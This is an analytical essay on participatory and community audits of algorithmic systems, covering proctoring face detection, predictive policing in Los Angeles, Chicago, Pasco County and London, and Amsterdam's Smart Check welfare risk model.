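Pocornie won on a different point. VU had taken seven months to start dealing with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams, but described this finding only as a lack of sufficient care. When VU asked Proctorio about the complaint, the company said nothing was wrong with the software. Its founder, Mike Olsen, later announced in *Our Commitment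 to Our Principles* that Proctorio was ending its contract with VU because of how the university had treated the complaint.

### What her login records could show

Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* gives some of the detail behind the ruling. Pocornie took 15 exams and got into 14 of them within a minute. The other login took two minutes. The software opens a chat with a support agent when someone fails the webcam test, and in that chat she worked out that her glasses were the problem. Since no other exam had a chat, Proctorio concluded that she had always passed in "two or less attempts", which would allow for one failed attempt at every exam.

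Login times also don't show what a student did to get in. If a lamp helped the software find Pocornie's face, the log would show a quick, normal login. She told Times Higher Education that her white classmates hadn't needed a lamp. A survey could have checked that by asking a random sample of students what they did to get past the camera.

Even the chat about the glasses doesn't rule out skin colour, because the two can act together. Imagine a detector that fails to find a face at these rates:

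| | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 2% | 4% |
| Darker skin | 4% | 20% |

A dark-skinned student would fail 20% of the time with her glasses on and 4% with them off, while a lighter-skinned student in the same glasses would fail 4% of the time. From the dark-skinned student's results alone, she and the support agent would both reasonably blame the glasses, though her skin tone also matters. To separate the causes, a tester would need pictures of many people of both skin tones, with and without glasses, in the same light.

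Fifteen exams are also too few for a student to tell whether the software treats their group worse. If it failed in 5% of logins by lighter-skinned students and 15% of logins by darker-skinned students, about a third of the darker-skinned students would still have no more than one failure in 15 exams, and about one in six of the lighter-skinned students would have two or more. A student's record can therefore look ordinary even if the software fails three times as often for their group.

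Nani Jansen Reventlow (2023) argued in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* that the Institute had preferred "neutral" explanations to Pocornie's experience. But the Institute had to rule on why the software had failed, and Pocornie's experience couldn't show that. Jansen Reventlow is more persuasive when she criticises VU for buying the software without investigating it. Nobody disputed that Pocornie had sometimes had trouble with it. A student can lose time in an exam even if she is wrong about the cause or can't prove it.

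### Tests on more faces

In 2021 the researcher Akash Satheesan noticed names in Proctorio's browser extensions that matched those in OpenCV, a free library of image software. Biometric Update's *3 proctoring app makers fidget as they are tested* reports his claim that the face detection failed on people of colour at least half the time. Black students had already described such failures, and some said the software missed their faces in every test they took (downes.ca, *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*). The students couldn't have identified the component responsible, but without complaints like theirs Satheesan might have had little reason to look for it.

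The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws tested Proctorio's face detection in October 2023, after the company refused to show it an outside audit of the software. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that the software detected Black faces worst. Proctorio objected that none of the pictures came from a webcam. RTL's failure rates may therefore not match those in real exams, but the objection doesn't explain why the software did worst on Black faces among pictures from the same collection. Proctorio could provide better evidence than RTL's test by publishing the audit. The Racism and Technology Center, which had an interest in the outcome, reviewed earlier research in *Current state of research* (2023) and concluded that every test had found darker faces harder to detect.

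A study of real exams avoids the objection about webcams. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined the reports that a rival product, Respondus Monitor, sent to lecturers at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They took one exam from each of four large science courses, with 357 students in all, and sorted the students into three groups by skin tone.

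| Average per exam | Darker (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for "missing from frame" | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of exam flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Face detected, women only | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| Face detected, men only | 81% | 87% | 94% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four fifths of the gap between the darkest and lightest skin-tone groups (3.96 of 4.88 flags), which suggests that face detection is the main cause.

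Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with the darkest skin fared worst. These women received 5.6 times as many flags as the lightest-skinned women. The comparison with dark-skinned men is less certain, because there were only 17 of them and the software detected their faces only slightly more often than the women's.

The researchers also watched 298 of the students' videos to look for other explanations. They found no significant difference between groups in apparent cheating, noise or movement. Darker- and medium-skinned students more often sat with the light behind or beside them, but across all students the position of the light had no clear connection with flags. Lighting could still be a factor, because light from behind might matter mainly for dark-skinned students, and the sample of 41 dark-skinned students is too small to tell.

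Lighting could also have distorted the skin-tone groups, because the researchers judged skin tone from a webcam picture taken at the start of the exam. A student in a dim room might have looked darker and also been harder to detect. Self-reported race doesn't depend on lighting, and it gave a similar result. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.8 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes. The sample probably understates the effect of bad connections, because students with slow internet often had no recording.

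Companies advise dark-skinned students to use more light. Yoder-Himes and colleagues accept that more light may help, but object that the advice reminds those students of a negative stereotype just before an exam, which can lower their marks. Proctorio says it is working to improve its face detection. All these tests examined versions from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how well today's software performs. A company that says it has fixed the problem could repeat the Louisville comparison on its current version.

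### Whether the flags find cheats

Students can report that the software wrongly suspected them, but they don't know how many cheaters it missed. In the Louisville videos, the researchers saw possible cheating by 12 students. Respondus had ranked eight of them as low priority for review, and the other four were among the 65 students it had ranked as medium or high priority. The researchers couldn't watch every video, and some cheating happens off camera, but following these rankings still looks like a poor use of lecturers' time.

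Bergmans and colleagues ran a controlled test at the University of Twente with 30 computer science students who volunteered for a mock exam. They asked six to cheat, five to act nervously and 19 to behave normally. Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had been asked to do what.

| | Cheats caught, out of 6 | Honest students suspected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio | 0 | 0 |
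| Human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

Six cheats are a small sample. Software that catches 40% of cheats would still miss all six about 5% of the time. These six were also unusually skilled and had nothing to lose, so the software may do better against other students.

The scores were also a poor guide to which recordings to watch. Another Dutch university recommends that staff review the 20% of recordings with the highest scores. With Proctorio's default settings, that 20% would have included one of the six students who cheated, about as many as a random 20% would.

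Human review didn't make up for this. Reviewers watched a recording in full only if its score was above 30 and spot-checked those at 20 or below, so they were likely to miss what the software had missed. They found whole recordings so boring that they began to click through the highlights instead. The software had flagged some students for street noise and others for looking away while they worked on paper. Most of the volunteers thought proctoring would discourage cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo that works only as long as people believe in it.

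### Participatory audits

Pocornie's complaint and the tests by Satheesan and RTL all concerned the same product, but nobody had planned them together. A participatory audit is a test in which affected people help choose the questions, supply the data or judge the results. It could connect a student's report to a suitable test much sooner.

Researchers led by the University of Glasgow tried out parts of this process with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents who had no expertise in AI. The workshops, described in University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), covered two systems. One predicts which Scottish patients will need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype, analyses young children's speech to help specialists understand the children's bonds with their carers.

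Participants easily identified possible problems, including some the developers didn't seem to have considered, but found it much harder to decide how to measure them. Step-by-step prompts and examples of measures other people had used helped. Participants also wanted to know the system's purpose and who was running the audit, to record benefits as well as harms, and to have a third option when neither "pass" nor "fail" fitted.

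Pocornie's case shows why researchers need students' help in choosing what to measure. Researchers could test the claim "the software can't see me" by measuring login time, failed attempts, restarts or lamp use, and she might do badly on one measure and look normal on another. Students are more likely than a statistician to know that login time is the wrong measure, though a statistician can work out how many students each comparison needs.

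*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops about generative AI with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. One ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They wanted more than an ordinary list of sources because Hawaiian practice puts great importance on the genealogy of knowledge, or how it passed from one source to the next. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should audit such systems together and should help decide who takes part and what an audit is for.

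Both projects designed audits but didn't test whether those audits find more faults than ordinary ones. The people the systems affect most directly were also largely absent. The Hawaiian workshops involved educators but not their pupils, and parents and teachers spoke for the children whose speech the Glasgow prototype analyses.

Auditors of proctoring software could recruit students to suggest what to vary, such as glasses, headscarves, lamps and shared rooms, and then to log in under each condition. With about 140 students in each of two groups, the auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 15%. Each student would log in once as she normally does at home and once without any extra light, so that the audit would count students who get in quickly only because they shine a lamp on their face.

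## Community investigations of predictive policing

Students know that proctoring software monitors them, and they can log in again with a lamp to see whether it helps. People whom the police have scored seldom get that chance. They may notice only that officers stop them more often or come to their door, which officers might do for reasons unrelated to software. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, found that four of the eight districts auditors visited didn't write to tell people that they were on a list.

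Speaking up is also riskier for people the police visit than it is for students. A man who complains about police visits may fear more of them, and his neighbours may wonder why officers keep calling on him. Much of what the public knows about these systems therefore comes from campaigners and reporters, who have combined interviews with documents that police forces released only after formal requests or lawsuits.

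### The feedback problem in crime data

Police learn about some crimes from residents' reports and about others when officers see them. Officers see crimes where they patrol, which depends on the last forecast, and their records then affect the next forecast.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police happen to start with 52 recorded offences in district A and 48 in district B. Every day, one patrol goes to the district with more records and finds two offences.

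| | A | B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| After 50 days, if only the patrol finds offences | 152 | 48 | 76% |
| After 50 days, if residents also report ten a day in each district | 652 | 548 | 54% |

Residents' reports keep the records much closer to the truth, but the patrol still goes to A every day because A always has more records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign (2017) used a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop but can't remove it unless someone also corrects the data used in the forecast.

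Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied the problem using drug offences in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's. Drug use seemed fairly evenly spread, yet two clusters of mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading forecasting company, for each day of 2011. It would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

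In a second run, they added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. Its forecasts for those places then rose further and further above its forecasts for everywhere else.

The first result depends on drug crime happening near users' homes. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this assumption by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. It also points out that the second result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. But that result relies on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose as a hypothetical and didn't measure. If patrols mainly deter crime, recorded crime in the patrolled places could fall instead.

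The simulation also used a type of crime that police mostly discover for themselves, whereas the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol only for thefts of and from vehicles, which owners usually report. The simulation is good evidence of how the loop works, but it probably overstates how strong the loop was in Los Angeles.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by the police department's analysts on others. The trial found no significant difference in the proportion of arrested people who belonged to ethnic minorities. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, but random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss. However, the trial compared the software only with analysts who also worked from past crime records,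 so it can't show that either was fair.

### Los Angeles

The LAPD also ran Operation LASER, which began in 2011. Analysts marked out zones with a lot of gun crime, where officers were to spend their spare time on duty. Each district also kept a list of at least 12 "Chronic Offenders" for officers to visit, check on and watch.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, investigated both programmes from Skid Row, a poor downtown neighbourhood. Its organiser Hamid Khan told Just Tech that this location was crucial to the work. According to The Intercept (2018), the group collected 300 survey responses, held focus groups, asked for police documents and sued when it didn't get them. One resident compared being asked how often she saw police to being asked how often she saw a bird.

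The survey is the weakest part of this evidence. It found that police stopped 2% of respondents at least 11 times a week, but 2% of 300 is six people, and the group hadn't drawn its sample at random. The documents are much stronger. They include a checklist from October 2017 that shows how the LAPD scored people:

- five points for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years
- five points for each incident involving a gun in the same period
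- five points for belonging to a gang
- five points for being on parole or probation
- one point for each "quality police contact"

A gang member on probation with six contacts would score 16, while a man with two recent arrests for violence and nothing else would score 10. The contacts create a loop like the one in the forecasts, because officers looking for a person on the list might stop him, which would add to his score. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept that people came off the list if officers didn't stop them. "I don't think it's an ideal system," he said. Nobody told people when they came off the list.

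MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that the coalition asked for an official review. The civilian commission that oversees the LAPD ordered one in August 2018. The Inspector General could search the department's database, which listed 637 people. Only 255 had a detailed score, and 44% of those had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

The points often didn't decide who went on the list. Five of the eight districts the auditors visited picked some people because officers informally suggested them, and two ignored the points entirely. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. One district's bulletins told officers to stop the person shown or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", which comes close to telling them to find an excuse. Campaigners could not have worked out how often such things happened from a few leaked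 or released pages.

The official figures fit the campaigners' account less well on other points. The coalition later repeated its case in an article for the LPE Project.

| Coalition's claim | What the Inspector General found |
|---|---|
| Nearly half of the people targeted were Black | 31% of active cases were Black and 53% were Latino |
| A fifth of those listed had no previous arrests or police contact | 18% had a score of zero, apparently because some districts didn't calculate scores |
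| Police kept poor neighbourhoods under constant watch | Officers spent about 30 minutes a day in each zone on stops and other work they had started themselves |

The coalition may have used different records for its first two claims. Even the lower figure for Black people is more than three times their share of the city's population, which the coalition puts at under a tenth. The Inspector General instead compared the list with arrests for violent crime, found that 34% of those arrests involved Black people, and concluded that the two roughly matched. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the list followed arrests, but it can't show whether the arrests were fair.

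The Inspector General also found that most people on the list had little or no recorded contact with officers as a result of being listed. In about 70% of the attempts to check on someone or make contact, officers couldn't find the person. But the auditors couldn't tell whether about half of the entries they examined were related to LASER. They found only one complaint that seemed to come from being on the list, but this means little because so many people didn't know they were on it. The auditors interviewed police staff but not people on the list.

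The patrol figures and the resident's remark about birds may both be accurate. Someone who sees police all day can say how heavily they patrol her street, but she cannot tell which cars came because of LASER, and most of them probably came for something else. Only the department's records can show how much a particular programme added to the patrols.

Those records were poor. About half of the patrol time credited to LASER zones in 2018 came from empty parked cars, and three of the zones contained police buildings. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. A research firm had reported much better results from LASER's first district, where murders fell from 36 to 16 in a year, but it had helped design the programme and received $413,000 for its work.

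The department stopped using the offender list in August 2018 without telling the public, and ended the rest of LASER in April 2019, a month after the review. Its spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The police chief, Michel Moore, still argued that data-driven methods had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years, and noted that the algorithms didn't use race. He dropped PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, he attributed the decision to the cost of the pandemic rather than the activists' concerns. The Inspector General had recorded a year earlier that the department got the software free.

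The coalition wants to abolish the police, and its report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (Community Resource Hub, 2018) explicitly didn't ask for more oversight. An overseer has good reason to check the coalition's figures, because it had already decided what should happen. But the coalition reached people whom the auditors didn't interview, obtained documents that anyone could then read, and asked for the audit that confirmed some of its most serious complaints.

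### Checking forecasts against recorded crime

Residents can't tell whether a forecast came true, because they don't know what it was. The Markup, a news site, obtained the forecasts that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of them with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and period, a success rate below 0.5%.

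The low rate in Plainfield is unlikely to mean that patrols prevented the predicted crimes, because a police captain told the reporters that officers had seldom used the forecasts, if at all.

A low success rate doesn't prove the software useless, though. Each forecast covered a box about 150 metres across for part of one day, and most such boxes will have no crime whatever anyone does. If a randomly chosen box had a crime 0.1% of the time, a success rate of 0.4% would be four times better than chance. In the Los Angeles trials, crime was almost twice as likely in places the algorithm chose as in places analysts chose, and the researchers estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%.

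A forecast's effect on residents therefore depends heavily on whether officers treat it as a reason to drive past or as a reason to suspect people. In January 2019, 74% of LAPD visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute. Driving past an empty street barely affects residents, but an officer who stopped someone because of a forecast that is wrong 99 times in 100 would have almost no grounds for the stop.

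### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, who was 22, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac write that he was surprised because he had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police. An algorithm had put him on a list of about 400 people with a high estimated risk of being involved in a shooting, as either the gunman or the victim.

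McDaniel later said in Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed* (The Verge, 2021) that the visits had made people in his neighbourhood suspect him of being an informer, and that he had been shot twice as a result. The forecast that he would be involved in a shooting had come true, but by his account this was partly because of the police. He knows what his neighbours said to him, but he can't prove why he was shot, and one case can't show whether the list generally put people in danger.

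*Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a policy institute, compared the 426 people on the 2013 list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, so the programme didn't seem to protect them. However, they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects after shootings, which wasn't its purpose.

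This doesn't contradict McDaniel. An average over 426 people could hide a few whom the visits endangered, particularly if the visits protected a few others. The police replied that RAND had studied an early version of the algorithm, which they had since improved. By 2017, when the Chicago Sun-Times obtained the scores after a long fight, the police had scored nearly 400,000 people. Reporters at the New York Times used the released data to work out roughly how the formula worked, which no individual could have done from his own score. They found that being young raised a score a great deal, while gang membership hardly affected it.

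The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, Chicago's inspector general criticised them as unreliable, partly because they counted arrests that hadn't led to a conviction.

### Pasco County, Florida

The sheriff's office in Pasco County scored people on their criminal records, counting arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges, and sent deputies to the homes of those with high scores. Unlike most people on police lists, these families knew something unusual was going on, because deputies kept coming back, often at night. When deputies found nothing else, they sometimes fined a parent for long grass or missing house numbers.

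Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi of the Tampa Bay Times interviewed families and former deputies for *Targeted* (2020), and checked what they heard against internal documents and police video. They found that the programme had listed nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18. One former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued. The video, which deputies recorded themselves, is harder to dispute than a family's memory of an aggressive visit.

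The Pasco sheriff's office said its method removed bias, and it cited a fall in burglaries and car thefts. The reporters found that property crime had fallen about as much in the largest neighbouring jurisdictions. Comparing Pasco with its neighbours is a better test than comparing it with its own past.

Four residents sued in 2021 with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled for $105,000, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights and promised not to restart the programme. No judge ruled on the evidence after a trial, but an admission by the agency is among the strongest forms of confirmation.

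### Britain

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after riots the previous summer, as a database that scored each suspected gang member's risk of violence. Amnesty International interviewed young people, youth workers and officials about it, and obtained police figures. Its report *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) found that 78% of the roughly 3,800 people listed were Black, while police figures suggested that Black people were responsible for 27% of serious youth violence. About 40% of those listed had no record of violence in the previous two years.

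The police said the Matrix was meant to prevent violence and save young lives. A later review for the Mayor of London gave them some support, finding that people offended less after they were added to it. But police tend to add people when their behaviour is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway.

In November 2018, the data protection regulator confirmed much of Amnesty's case. It found serious breaches of the law, including a failure to distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Four years later, facing a legal challenge, the police accepted that the Matrix had breached the right to private life and agreed to remove more than a thousand people rated low risk. They closed the Matrix in February 2024.

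Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) drew on freedom of information requests and interviews, and found that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used technology to try to predict crime. Hope Chilokoa-Mullen, who works with young people at the 4Front Project in London, told Amnesty that officers had handcuffed children as young as 15 on the ground in an area police called a crime hotspot. She could report how police used the hotspot label, but not whether software or an officer had applied it.

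The headline figure combines two different practices. Thirty-two forces had used tools that forecast crime by place, and only 11 had used tools that score individuals. Amnesty overstates the case on its campaign page when it says that the technology picks suspects "purely" by skin colour, address and social background. PredPol, for instance, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and any racial bias comes through those records. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that hotspot patrols are a basic part of community policing.

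About 19,000 people have backed Amnesty International UK's call for a ban on predictive policing, but in August 2025 the government announced £4 million for prototypes of an AI crime map, which it wants working across England and Wales by 2030. Earlier that year, the campaign group Statewatch used freedom of information requests to reveal that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data could predict who would commit murder. The ministry said this was only research. Statewatch and officials disagreed over whether the data included people without convictions, and nobody outside government can settle that without seeing the data.

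### Residents who want more policing

Campaign groups hear mostly from people whom the police have treated badly. A shopkeeper who wants more police patrols has little reason to attend a focus group about surveillance. In a Gallup poll of Black Americans in the summer of 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, 61% wanted the police to spend the same amount of time in their area, 20% wanted them to spend more and 19% wanted them to spend less.

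That was a national poll, so the answers in a LASER zone might have been different. People could also want more patrols and still object to secret lists. A mother, for example, could want officers on her corner at night but object to deputies waking her son because of a score. According to the Los Angeles Times, supporters of LASER argued that much violent crime happens in poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That is a fair reason to patrol those neighbourhoods, but it doesn't justify listing people with one violent arrest or none.

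Los Angeles had a way to ask residents what they wanted. Elucd, a technology company, was already surveying people in the city through adverts on their phones and sometimes sent the LAPD summaries. Its three standard questions covered whether people felt safe, trusted the police and had confidence in their department, but not whether they wanted more patrols or knew about LASER. The Inspector General recommended that the department consider asking communities before it introduced another programme like LASER.

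The same feedback problem can also leave residents with fewer patrols than they want. Lum and Isaac note that people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. If residents of one district report 80% of burglaries and those of another report 40%, software will rank the two districts equally when the second has had twice as many burglaries. Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime could reveal the difference. The American survey produces national estimates, so a city would have to run its own, with enough respondents in each district to compare districts.

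## What agencies did when they consulted affected people

Some agencies have consulted affected people in advance, as the Los Angeles Inspector General suggested. What the agencies did next shows whether officials change a decision after hearing what these people know. Amsterdam provides the best evidence, because its welfare recipients gave written advice on a risk score in March 2022, and the city later tried the score on real applications and helped reporters test it.

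### Amsterdam's risk score

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients with software that factored in their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam suspended the system, and told reporters it had never run code to check whether the score flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam had used a crude scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 it began to design a fairer system called Smart Check.

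A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city designed Smart Check to take over this first reading because it wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

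The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which features of an application went with errors. It used 15 data points. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government software, says these came from the population register and the application, and covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and previous benefits. The model largely added up separate contributions from these data points, so staff could see what had raised a score. If an application scored above 0.56, an enforcement officer checked whether it deserved investigation. A second employee then investigated, and a third made the decision.

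### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on benefits. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with its members twice more. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters.

In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, summarises the council's objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age, among other things, as a sign of fraud. They thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and noted in their letter that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city ran algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

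The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, and by using fewer variables overall. It responded to the second objection by taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it still planned to score every applicant. It rejected the advice to stop, and the Participation Council ended its involvement. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

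Paul de Koning, the consultant who ran the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That doesn't answer the council's numerical argument about the 3%. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. If more than half of those investigations found nothing, investigators could establish a problem for at most 3.5% of people, which is close to the council's figure. The city reasonably replied that a more accurate model would mean fewer unnecessary investigations, but this depended on the model working.

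### Choosing a kind of fairness

The city's analysts got their first results in May 2022, two months after the advice. They had run the model on about a year of past applications, and experts had re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

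There are several ways to measure such a gap, and they can disagree. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the city's original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

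The first three rows suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that its flags on Dutch applicants were less reliable. The second and third rows are based on the same count of people, divided by different totals. In these data, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation (13.7 ÷ 25.9 and 17.7 ÷ 43.9). Because those shares differ, a model with equal rates for both groups in the second row would have unequal rates in the third. The shares also depend on staff judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

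The city chose to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. People who had been investigated might have had useful views on that choice, but the Participation Council had withdrawn by the time the test results arrived.

To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

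Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, warned that the correction could make the model fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women. Checking every such combination would soon leave too few people in each group to measure fairness.

### What the pilot measured

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging an application was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants, so the model probably overestimated how many applications needed investigation. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations.

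The bias was harder to fix because it had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other people, and women 22% more often than men. The reporters' analysis also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' account of its performance seems more reliable to me, because they published their code and the totals behind their findings. But they depended on the city to run their tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

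The gap between men and women may fairly be called "inconclusive". Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (about 80) and 12.2% of the women (about 98). Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one pilot in six.

In November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped it that month because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. He later told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had proposed piloting a heavily biased algorithm. The elected city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

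### What the Participation Council got right

| Participation Council's objection, March 2022 | What the pilot added |
|---|---|
| Using age is discriminatory | Nothing, because the city had already removed age |
| The system could discriminate | Gaps by sex, nationality and parenthood, some of which may be due to chance |
| It would add little of value | More investigations and no clear gain in accuracy |
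| It uses too much data to find too little | A weaker case for the city, though this remains a judgement about privacy |
| It lacks democratic control | Nothing, though officials told elected councillors about the project only in the month they planned to start the pilot |

Its most accurate prediction was that Smart Check would add little. It made that prediction before anyone had tested the model, and a group that expected every such project to fail would also have been right about this one, so this case alone can't show whether the members had seen something the city's analysts had missed. Their more specific contribution was to identify variables that the city then agreed to remove.

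The Participation Council also couldn't have produced the city's finding about its caseworkers. Van der Vliet said the council's members had always known the existing process discriminated, but the city's test showed in which direction. Amsterdam could have learned this by testing the caseworkers alone, without building a model. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

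### How Amsterdam describes the advice

Open Research Amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check, and that the elected council's concerns "reflected" those of the Participation Council. The removal of variables supports the first claim. The second shows that the two councils agreed, but not that the Participation Council had influence. The city continued the project for 20 months after the advice to stop, and Groot Wassink ended it after seeing the pilot and receiving de Zwart's recommendation.

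This longer account reports that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, but a short summary elsewhere on Open Research Amsterdam mentions only the council's "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The city last changed its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025. The entry marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages the city claimed before the pilot, including that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

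### Refusals in official records

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that official records often lose advice not to build a system. They build on James Scott's idea that states simplify what they govern. An agency records participation in categories it has chosen beforehand, such as the number of meetings held or concerns about data security. A demand not to build the system fits none of these categories, so it tends to be left out of the record even when officials are sincere. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap".

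The researchers read 22 documents about three American systems. For each document, they noted whose voice appears, which words describe the public's contribution and the agency's decision, and how prominently the public features. They also looked for claims that residents had made elsewhere but the document omits.

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment to its hotline. The county's published FAQ mentions six community meetings, and its process evaluation lists county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as consulted. None of the documents mentions participation by the families whose records are used to calculate the score. An outside ethics review said it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool, but it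 didn't address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

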